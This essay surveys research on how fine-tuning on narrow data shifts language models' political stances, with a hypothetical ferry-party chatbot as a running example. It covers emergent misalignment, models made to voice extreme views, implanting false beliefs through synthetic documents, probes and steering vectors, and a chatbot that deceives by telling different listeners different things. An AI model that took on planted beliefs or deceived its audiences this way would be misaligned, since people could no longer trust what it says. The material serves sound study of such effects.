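Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model's answers noisier. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They then prompted each model to play 100 different personas and asked each persona 30 questions about moral values, ten times over. They measured repeatability as one divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. It fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, which means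 the typical spread of the answers grew to about two and a half times and four times its original size, respectively.

After training on secure code, most of the answers that varied did so by only one point on the six-point scale, but after training on insecure code, answers often varied by two points or more. Even the harmless secure-code training made GPT-4o's ratings more extreme, raising the share at either end of the scale from 19% to 48%. Fine-tuning itself can therefore be part of the reason a model trained on political speech seems to have gained stronger convictions.

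### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how ideology generalises from training data that few people would call extreme. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base warns that taxes on capital and profits are especially damaging, while the left-leaning answer recommends progressive taxes on income and wealth. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep other topics out.

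They then asked the models about subjects absent from training. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p in category k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the prompt. If the original model averages 0.55 and the fine-tuned one 0.36, the shift is −0.19, which is a move to the right. Averaging over all the prompts in a category gives the category's shift.

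Across ten topics, the mean shift was −0.19 after right-leaning training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. The table shows six of the ten, with figures from a repeat run in the paper's appendix.

| Topic | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
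| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The three copies learned from the same questions, in the same format and with the same number of examples. Two of them moved in opposite directions on every topic, which neither noise nor a loss of restraint can explain. The shifts also appeared on everyday subjects such as food and holidays, but answers to a control set of questions about hobbies and games barely changed. Scores on a mathematics benchmark stayed within one percentage point of the original, so the training had not simply impaired the models in general.

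The balanced model moved slightly right on all ten topics, by about 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. If the shifts in the appendix are measured against the balanced control instead of the original model, the rightward shift shrinks to about 0.15 and the leftward one grows to about 0.25.

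The researchers also checked the results with 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, which a simple program could score without a judge. The right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-trained model 84%.

They also compared the models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The original model was closer to Democrats by 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning training widened this gap to 0.072. Right-leaning training narrowed it to 0.008, so that model had moved right but was about equally similar to both parties' voters.

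Data that a business might realistically use had nearly as much effect. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant and attentive to discrimination, produced a shift of +0.15. Practical advice on finance and pricing produced a shift of −0.14 or +0.13, depending on which side's economics it favoured. A company that trained a model on such data could make it more partisan without meaning to.

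One explanation for the wider effects of narrow training is based on similarity and does not assume that the model imitates a particular speaker. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's harmfulness on a question depends strongly on how close the question is to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with closer questions drawing more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper concludes that the effect differs from a change of persona.

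Training Graham's political models on right-leaning economics moved their answers about criminal justice at least as far as their answers to new economics questions, so for these models the distance between topics is a poor guide to how much answers will shift. However, topics that seem far apart to a reader could still be close in a model's internal representation, and Graham and colleagues did not measure that distance.

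The right-trained models became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, while the left-trained ones preferred left and anticlockwise. The effects were small, and choices between east and west did not change. This result also fits association better than the idea that the models imitate a speaker, because a free-market economist, for example, has no reason to favour the right-hand path.

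### How tone, example answers and persona prompts compare

Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the friendly manner of a standard chatbot, keeping their content and structure. Averaged over the ten topics in the appendix figures, the rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 and the leftward shift from 0.19 to 0.16. The speaker explanation predicts this, because an answer that sounds like the standard chatbot is evidence that the standard chatbot is still speaking. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, with harmful training data, a relevant subject was not enough to cause the broad effect, and the structure or phrasing of the responses also mattered.

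Tone made little difference to the forced choices. With the chatbot manner, the right-trained model chose the left-leaning option 27% of the time instead of 23%, and the left-trained one 83% instead of 84%. Tone may therefore affect how openly partisan a model's free text is more than which side the model picks. The judge may also rate academic prose as more partisan than a friendly version of the same argument.

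To see what GPT-4.1 would do without fine-tuning, the researchers used few-shot prompting. They put five of the economics answers into the prompt and told the model to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different selections of answers. On new economics questions, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, left-leaning examples moved the model by about 0.15, compared with 0.21 for fine-tuning in the same comparison, but right-leaning examples moved it by only about 0.01.

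Graham and colleagues conclude that putting a few examples in a prompt is an easy way to predict which direction fine-tuning will move a model. Their figures support this for the left-leaning data but not for the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning on the same material moved it 0.28 to the right. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contained five answers and the training set contained 200.

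The researchers also tried role-play prompting, telling the original model that it was an economist whose framework emphasised market efficiency. This moved its answers on economics questions 0.35 to the right, further than fine-tuning did. On other subjects, the prompt strongly changed the model's tone, but it shifted the ideology less, and less coherently, than the few-shot examples did. The answers read like an academic economist's comments on the subject, without the policy views that the training data conveyed.

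This doesn't fit the simplest version of the speaker explanation well, because the researchers had used the same persona prompt to write the right-leaning training answers. If identifying the speaker were enough, naming the speaker should have worked at least as well as showing the model the speaker's answers. It may have worked less well because the word "economist" implies less about politics than 200 answers that always favour lower taxes and lighter regulation. Similarly, a chatbot for the ferry party may sound right but lack the party's views on school meals if its prompt contains only a short description of a party member.

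### A smaller model and diluted data

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open model, using LoRA. The mean shifts were smaller: −0.04 after right-leaning training and +0.09 after left-leaning training. The balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so its rightward shift on this measure could come from training on economics of any kind.

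The forced choices give better support. Gemma originally picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time. That share fell to 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training, and rose to 46% after left-leaning training. Longer training and a larger LoRA addition mostly increased the shifts, so these settings may explain part of the difference from GPT-4.1.

The researchers also tried to prevent the effect by mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary assistant answers on subjects such as programming and productivity. The left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half of its shift and remained significantly to the left of the original on all ten topics. The right-trained model ended up close to the original, with a mean shift of −0.02 and significant changes on only two topics, environment and science.

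Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left-wing lean, which right-leaning data has to overcome. In the odds formula, the conservative speaker starts with lower odds, and the ordinary answers lower them further. The ferry party is on the left, so general helpfulness data might do less than its staff expect to stop ferry politics from spreading to other subjects. The test covered only one proportion of added data, and a larger share might work better.

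### Why one model became more extreme on both sides

Some of the fine-tuned models produced answers far more extreme than anything in their training data. Models trained on right-wing data made claims about innate differences between ethnic groups, and models trained on left-wing data expressed openness to political violence. Graham and colleagues tested for extreme answers with 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing views. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

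| Training answers | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced, assistant tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning, assistant tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The right-trained academic model scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts and 0.31 on the left-wing ones. If it had simply adopted a conservative economist's views, it should not have become more willing to defend revolution. The balanced model matched it on the right-wing prompts, so the right-leaning content added nothing measurable there. A loss of restraint would produce both results.

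Many of the prompts state an extreme claim as a shared premise or ask the model to argue for it, so a model that has merely stopped objecting will score highly on both the left-wing and right-wing sets. The academic tone may also contribute, because a professor who can argue for any thesis will argue for an unpleasant one. With the assistant tone, the right-trained model scored 0.29 on right-wing prompts and only 0.14 on left-wing ones, which is close to what the speaker explanation predicts.

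Prompts that suggest no answer distinguish better between the two explanations. The researchers asked eight "What do you think about…?" questions, each naming a social group or a subject such as gay marriage, and collected 20 answers to each. The judge found extreme content in 28% of answers from the right-trained academic model, 1% from the left-trained model and none from the balanced or original models. If training had only removed the model's restraint, the balanced model should have produced extreme content too. The 28% figure is very uncertain because it rests on only eight questions (95% confidence interval 7% to 48%). The rate fell to 2% when the training answers had the assistant tone.

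Loss of restraint therefore seems to explain much of how these models respond to leading questions, while the side taken in the training answers explains what they volunteer. The ferry party's staff need to check for both. A chatbot trained only on moderate speeches about public ownership might never bring up violence, but still agree when a voter suggests sinking a private operator's boats.

### An essay on evolution in the style of Donald Trump

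Economics answers contain opinions as well as a style, so they cannot show the effect of style alone. A researcher tried to separate the two in an experiment described in an online forum post. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Trump's posts. The same model then labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than as right-wing.

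The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on natural history excerpts rewritten in Trump's style, on the original excerpts and on an even mixture of the two, then gave each model the Political Compass Test ten times. The model trained on the Trump-style text scored as significantly more authoritarian, and the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction. Because the excerpts were about natural history, the change is hard to attribute to political arguments in the data. The speaker explanation predicts this change, since a speaker who sounds like Trump is likely to share some of his views.

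The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of one forum post and one questionnaire. Kamal and colleagues found that the questionnaire's scores depend on the prompt's wording and can shift after training on neutral text. The copy trained on the original essay partly addresses the second problem by showing the effect of the subject alone. A fuller test would also train a copy on the essay rewritten in another vivid style with different political associations, to see whether the scores moved the other way.

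GPT-4o-mini may also have added more than style. Its "neutral" label rules out an obvious argument for a policy, but a rewritten passage could still contain boasts, insults or talk of winners and losers. A reader might see these as part of Trump's style or his beliefs.

### Sports teams without a partisan direction

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a weaker clue and got a less orderly result. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to prefer sports teams from the American South, and another on 98 examples to prefer teams from coastal states. Every example asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave only a team's name as the answer. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

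He registered nine questions in advance, on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties, and asked the models to answer each with a number from 0 to 9. He read the probabilities of the five most likely answers instead of sampling one. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points.

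The two models' answers shifted in similar ways, though, and not consistently to the left or right. Their answers showed more support for the right to bear arms than the original model's did, which is usually a conservative position, but they also supported abortion. Both models sometimes rated support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9. They often rated support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original answered 5.

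Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual answers, collecting 50 explanations for each. Some defended the number, but others contradicted it, changed the subject or made no sense. The Southern model gave conflicting explanations for its rating of 1 for gay marriage, including that it did not support gay marriage, that the answer should have been 9, and that marriage equality is a basic human right. The coastal model gave incoherent explanations more often. The original model nearly always gave a straightforward explanation, usually after a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions.

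Terry suggests that the models may have lost some coherence and be producing noise. He also suggests that they may have learned to express opinions instead of staying neutral, because every training example was a plain answer to a question about a personal preference. This would fit the move from 5 to 0 on immigration enforcement, since a model that declines to take sides would answer roughly 5. Noise fits the answers about gay marriage better, because random changes could only lower a rating of 9.

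The form of the data may also have made it hard for the model to infer what kind of person was speaking. A real supporter from the South has one favourite team, or perhaps one in each sport, but this model had to name 99 favourites in answer to the same question. The speaker who best fits those answers may be one who picks names at random. The test also used only one wording, and a different prompt might have produced a clearer pattern or none.

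### When style brings positions with it

Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on opinions about music, using 100 questions. This dataset was about as far from politics as Terry's team names and only slightly larger. The right-leaning answers came from a conservative, working-class American who prefers country music, and the left-leaning ones from a progressive who listens to pop, indie and hip-hop. In the appendix figures, the right-leaning answers moved the model's scores on the ten political topics by an average of −0.22 and the left-leaning ones by +0.15, about as much as the economics answers did.

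The music answers revealed more about the speaker. Asked what to play for children, the conservative recommended Johnny Cash and songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy". A remark like this shows an attitude to culture and family life, while the name of a football team mostly shows where someone lives. The experiments used different models and training settings, so the content of the data may not account for the whole difference.

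A vivid persona is not always tied to one political side. Another set of music answers imitated a snobbish professor who loves classical music. The resulting model moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on politics outside the West (+0.10), and its average shift was close to zero. Graham and colleagues think that such a professor does not clearly fit right-wing politics.

A model seems most likely to pick up positions along with a style when the wording suggests a recognisable kind of person, the pretraining data contains plenty of such people's opinions, and the training examples are consistent with one another. Trump's posts and the economics answers meet all three conditions. Bare team names meet them poorly, and the result of training on them was closer to disorder, perhaps with a new willingness to voice opinions.

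The ferry party's speeches are consistent and distinctive, but pretraining text hardly mentions so small a party, so fine-tuning may teach the model to imitate a similar kind of speaker that is more common in that text. "Our water, our boats" could come from a socialist who wants public services or a nationalist who wants fewer outsiders. A chatbot that imitates the nationalist could defend the ferries in exactly the party's style but contradict the party on immigration.

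To find out, the staff could fine-tune three more copies of the model. They would train the first on the party's speeches, rewritten in a plain assistant tone to keep the positions but remove most of the style. They would train the second on ferry timetables and weather notices rewritten in the party's style, and the third on the same texts unaltered. They would then ask all three about immigration, schools and policing, several times and in several wordings. If the second copy takes consistent positions that the third does not, training on the style has changed the model's politics, and the staff can check whether those positions match the party's.

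## Whether a model that repeats a position believes it

Suppose the ferry party's chatbot passes every test so far. It opposes a sale in all four wordings and sides with the party on the harbour and the buses. Whether it believes that the ferries should stay public, or only produces the sentences of people who do, depends on what belief requires, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that.

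Voters also have to judge whether politicians believe the positions they repeat. A councillor may publicly defend a policy she opposed in her party's private meeting. People who doubt a politician's sincerity look at how she votes, what she says in private and what she does after leaving office. Even a sincere statement may not settle whether the speaker believes it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that such a person believes the races are equal in this way or that she doesn't.

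### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot plays a character and has no beliefs or true voice of its own underneath. The text at the start of a conversation describes a speaker, and the model continues it with what such a speaker would probably say. On this view, a chatbot playing a knowledgeable assistant says that the capital of France is Paris because that answer fits the character.

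Their main example is the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, while a chatbot generates answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The ferry party's staff could try a similar test. After the chatbot has opposed a sale ten times, they could ask which event turned it against private operators and regenerate the answer twenty times. They might get twenty different events, all leading to the same stance.

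Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to distinguish three ways a chatbot can say something false. A chatbot that is making things up gives widely varying answers. One that plays an honest but misinformed character gives nearly the same answer each time. One that plays a deceiver may be just as consistent with one listener, but it changes its answer depending on what each listener knows. A deceptive car dealer, for example, lies about the mileage only to buyers who haven't seen it. A ferry chatbot that opposes a sale when talking to deckhands and hints at one when talking to investors would fit this last description.

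A language model might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Critics of machine belief often object that a model only predicts the next token, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this a mistake because it infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection similarly favours reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product.

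The role-play account can survive this objection, since the game of 20 questions is evidence about behaviour, whatever the training goal. But that evidence comes from a chatbot that has no reason to settle on one object. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, and they concede that it is unclear how well the metaphor fits models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They answer that a fine-tuned model's talk of its own desires is no safer to take literally, so the role-play description remains useful. This is more a reason for caution than an argument that fine-tuning cannot produce beliefs. If the ferry model only ever produces one character after training on ten years of speeches, calling that character a role does little to predict what the chatbot will do next.

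### Behaving and reasoning as a believer would

Other philosophers identify belief with a pattern of behaviour, thought and feeling. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel writes that believing plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Nothing more has to be true of the believer's brain. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which a person has if they reliably act, think and feel like an extravert.

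The feelings are a difficulty for machines. Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of the pattern, so a system without any would be an in-between case at best. He therefore proposes the term belief*, with an asterisk, for the pattern without the experience. A language model has a belief* that P if, roughly:

- it consistently states P when someone asks about P
- it often states P when P is relevant to another subject
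- it rarely denies P or claims not to know
- it draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs*
- these tendencies are stable unless it receives new evidence

When he applied these conditions in early 2025, he found that models met them for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. Asked to choose between waffles and eggs, ChatGPT sometimes picked one, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither. Those models are no longer current, but the breakfast example is a better guide to political positions than the factual one, because a preference has no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent.

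Some philosophers object that a science of belief should study the machinery that produces the behaviour. In the ferry party case, a chatbot that had memorised answers to a thousand questions could pass a test on those questions without understanding any of them. Schwitzgebel replies that people care about one another's beliefs because they want to know what others will do, feel and infer. If an alien with completely different internal machinery recoiled from plaid dungarees in all the ways a human does, most people would say it found them hideous. The memorising chatbot is not a counterexample, because it would fail on any question it had not memorised.

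An actor is a harder case. A man playing a privatiser on stage may argue for a sale all evening, then sign a petition against it in the pub afterwards. His wider dispositions show that he doesn't believe his lines, which is why testers ask a model to step out of its role. If the ferry model never did so, it would have a belief* on the dispositional account, but Shanahan and colleagues would still call it role-play, and no behavioural test could decide between the two views.

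Inconsistent behaviour need not mean a complete absence of belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023), a critique of Schwitzgebel's dispositional approach, describes a man called Ben who learns that a bridge on his route to work is closed. Ben complains to his wife and starts planning a new route, as a believer would, but his later behaviour does not fit the belief. Schwitzgebel accepts leaving such cases undecided. A chatbot that opposed a ferry sale in conversation but included the proceeds in a draft budget would be another such case.

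### Standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model, because behaviour is limited evidence when the system cannot be paid for honest answers and its only actions are words. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. A probe is a small separate program that receives some of these numbers, but not the text, and classifies the statement as true or false. If a probe succeeds, the model may be marking statements internally as true or false. They set four standards for calling such a mark belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

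- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** rewording a statement leaves the reading unchanged, and negating it reverses the reading.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the mark when it produces answers.

A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it detects truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy on common facts was above 80%, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had detected a feature that correlated with truth in sentences without "not", rather than truth itself.

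Testing whether a model uses its internal representation of truth requires changing its activations. Researchers alter them so that a statement the model had represented as true is represented as false, then check whether its answers get worse in the expected way. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that had recommended an umbrella for a walk in the rain recommends a newspaper after such a change.

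These standards are hard to apply to politics. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", from tests of accuracy, and "The council should keep the ferries" would be excluded for the same reason. They propose establishing the method on settled facts and then, if the representation proves uniform, using it on subjects where nobody knows the correct answers. They acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity, since other researchers found that the internal direction for truth differed between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

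A probe could also pass the accuracy test by tracking something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe. For the ferry model, the likely alternative is what the party says. The staff could check for this with a factual claim that the party gets wrong. If the party says the ferries made a profit in a year when the accounts show a loss, and the model has learned the accounts, a probe that tracks truth should mark the claim as false, while one that tracks the party line should mark it as true.

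### Six tests for the ferry model

The accounts disagree about what belief is, but they call for much of the same evidence. The staff could collect it as follows:

| Test | What the staff do | Result that counts against a held position |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen case | Describe a plan to lease the harbour cranes to a private firm for 30 years, without naming any party | The model approves the lease, or answers only with the slogan |
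| Consequences | Ask for a five-year council budget | The budget includes money from selling the fleet |
| Defence | Have a second model argue for a sale over several turns | The model changes sides without new evidence, or never answers the argument |
| Reasoning | Tell the model to think through the question at length before answering | Its conclusion changes from one attempt to the next |
| Dropping the act | Say that it was trained on one party's speeches and ask for its actual view | It gives the stock assistant's neutral answer |
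| Unprompted use | Ask for a plan to improve winter travel to the mainland | The plan hands the route to a private company |

The crane question leaves out party names because, as in the bill co-sponsorship test, a model could otherwise answer based on who made the proposal. Asking the model for reasons would strengthen the defence test. Terry's sports-trained models, which sometimes gave explanations that contradicted their ratings, would fail that version.

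The stock model should take the same tests, with and without a prompt describing the party, because it may oppose the crane lease anyway.

### Implanting false facts

The closest experiment to these tests concerns facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims, then measured how firmly the models held them. The 24 claims fell into four groups: plausible events from after the model's training data ended, false accounts of earlier events, subtle technical errors (such as Roman concrete healing itself with methane from the air), and obvious falsehoods (such as gravity following an inverse cube law).

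They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one.
- **Mechanistic editing:** a program altered selected weights to replace one association with another, for example changing the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** the model trained on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

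To measure generality, they set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature might have to program a smart oven, describe a bakery's safety rules or estimate its maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns. They then used probes to examine the model's internal representations.

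| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High, except for obvious falsehoods | Fell sharply under challenge | Resembled truth on a standard probe, but a stricter one told it apart |
| Mechanistic editing | Low | Low | Mostly distinguishable from truth |
| Synthetic documents | High, except for some obvious falsehoods | Mostly held, except for some obvious falsehoods | Resembled truth, and the stricter probe missed most of the plausible claims |

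Slocum and colleagues told a copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned to pretend that the false claim was true. It did this well when answering ordinary questions about the claim, but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The copy trained on documents mostly kept to the claim under the same instruction, and the researchers conclude that it was not simply pretending. The result shows at least that fine-tuning and a request to pretend can produce different behaviour, even when the answers to direct questions look alike.

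In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, the researchers had a trained model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions. The model stuck to the implanted claims about as often as before. When it reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. Long deliberation may therefore be a weaker test of a position than one might expect.

The depth of belief also varied with the test. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when told to criticise a text that stated it. The scores also exclude answers the judge found ambiguous, so they would miss a political model's lapses into neutrality.

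When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that required it to apply the claim. A model trained on the ferry party's ten years of speeches, which repeat the same talking points, may have the same weakness. The staff would see good answers to "Should the council sell the ferries?" and poor answers to questions about budgets and cranes. Adding more leaflets, reports, letters and worked decisions might help more than adding speeches.

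Training on conversations could implant the claims as well as training on documents, but only when the model learned to predict both sides of the conversation. Training it to predict only the assistant's replies, which is the standard practice, worked less well. The staff's plan to pair voters' questions with passages from speeches could have the same problem if the model is trained to predict only the passages.

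Training on documents alone also made models bring up the implanted claim where it had little relevance. When the researchers asked a model which false claim it had recently learned, it sometimes named the implanted one, but it did so about as often when they asked for a true claim. They infer that training had made the subject more prominent, regardless of what the model treated as true. Similarly, if a ferry chatbot mentions boats in an answer about school meals, that is evidence only that ferries have become prominent in the model. The winter travel question is more informative because the right plan depends on the party's position.

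### Why political values differ from facts

Slocum and colleagues say they studied isolated factual claims, and that implanting values or connected systems of belief may be different. It should differ in several respects.

A false fact conflicts with other things the model has learned. Many recipes in the pretraining data give 350°F, so challenging the model can bring back the correct answer. The pretraining data includes people who support public ownership and people who oppose it, but no correct answer. If the ferry model drops its position when told to say what it "actually" thinks, it will probably return to the neutral manner of a stock assistant, which developers also trained into it. This would show that the party's persona was shallower than the assistant's, but not that the model had a hidden opinion.

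Factual claims and political positions also differ in how they should respond to argument. A model that drops a false claim about baking temperature after a debate has improved. A councillor who stops supporting public ownership after hearing about the ferries' losses may have weighed the evidence or caved in, and one who never changes position may be principled or stubborn. Schwitzgebel's last condition, stability unless new evidence appears, suggests giving the ferry model both weak and strong arguments, because a model that believes its position should change it more in response to the strong ones.

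The training texts also differ in that synthetic documents present a claim as fact, while a speech presents it as somebody's view. A model can learn to predict "we will never sell" just by learning that the party opposes a sale, without opposing one itself. Whether it also opposes a sale when no one has mentioned the party is a separate question.

Parties do make factual claims, though, and these suit the experiment. If the speeches say that a neighbouring island's fares doubled after it sold its boats, the staff can use Slocum and colleagues' methods to test whether the model treats this as true, for instance by asking it to estimate a family's yearly travel costs there. They should also check that the fares did double, because a campaign chatbot that firmly believes a false statistic is worse than one that drops it when challenged.

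### Political directions and neurons

If a model has political beliefs, its activations might reveal them. Many researchers look for a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations that rises or falls with some property of the text. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several ways to find one from pairs of contrasting political statements. The simplest to follow is to subtract the averages:

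u = average activations for right-wing statements − average activations for left-wing statements

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for right-wing statements and (1, 1) for left-wing ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives u = (2, 0). To score a new text, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in u and add the results. The right-wing average scores 6 and the left-wing average scores 2, so a text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, on the right-wing side of the midpoint of 4. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for both groups. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a positive multiple of u to its activations as it writes, which can push its answers to the right.

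Directions of this sort also exist in models that nobody has fine-tuned on partisan text. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three such models to write as members of the US Congress. A weighted sum of the activations could estimate where each member stood on a left-right scale based on voting records. The same sums also estimated the slant of news outlets, and changing the activations steered the text to the left or right. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) takes such evidence as a sign that ideology is part of a model's internal structure and not merely a surface pattern in its text. That seems right, but a model needs such a structure to imitate both parties, so finding it does not show that the model believes what either party says.

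Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal cause of the spread from one political topic to others that Chen and colleagues had found. Using the same dataset, they fine-tuned left- and right-leaning copies of four small models on each of six topics. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation, while the two copies processed the same text:

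score = √(sum of squared differences in activation / number of tokens)

For each of six topics, they kept the top 5% of neurons. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons and the rest topic-specific. The general neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for any one topic were selected for all six.

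The researchers tested these neurons by copying their activations from a right-leaning model into the original model as it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics, whereas copying a topic's own neurons mostly affected that topic. They also repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the average error, which measures unwanted change on other topics, from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce it. The paper reports a reduction of 20.6%, apparently by writing the drop of about 0.21 as a percentage. Relative to the starting value, the error fell by about a third, so most of the spread to other topics remains unexplained.

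The name "general political neurons" may also be too specific. The score does not adjust for how active a neuron normally is, so neurons with large activations could rank highly in any comparison between two models. A better control would freeze equally active neurons that were not selected. The models were also instructed to write an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective", and the judge could only choose between left and right. The neurons may therefore control how a model acts partisan on request rather than what it believes.

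Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to display and to avoid traits such as sycophancy, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases. When they later fine-tuned the models, shifts along a vector correlated strongly with changes in the corresponding trait. The method needs only a description of the trait, so the ferry party's staff could make a vector for "speaks as a supporter of public ferries" and use it to find which speeches move the model furthest along it. But the vector would come from a model they had told to play such a supporter, so a high score would mean the chatbot resembled that performance.

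### Belief or knowledge of how partisans talk

A political journalist can predict what both parties will say about a ferry sale without agreeing with either. A language model trained on both parties' texts needs the same knowledge, and one way to store it is as a left-right direction in its internal activations. Finding that direction therefore does not show whether the model takes a side, or which one.

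Greater activity along the direction is not enough to show belief either, because a prompt can produce it. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), researchers prompted models to adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints, with no fine-tuning, and compared how the models represented 10,000 common English words. The viewpoint changed how the words were related, and consistent patterns for each persona appeared in the second half of the network's layers. An instruction to play a conservative therefore changes far more than the model's choice of slogans, but the changes disappear when the instruction is deleted. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that their standard probe classified prompted falsehoods as true, even though the falsehoods did not hold up when the model was challenged.

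Their stricter probe has the opposite problem. It could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, but it may have partly detected the odd style of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may represent a falsehood differently from real knowledge and still believe it.

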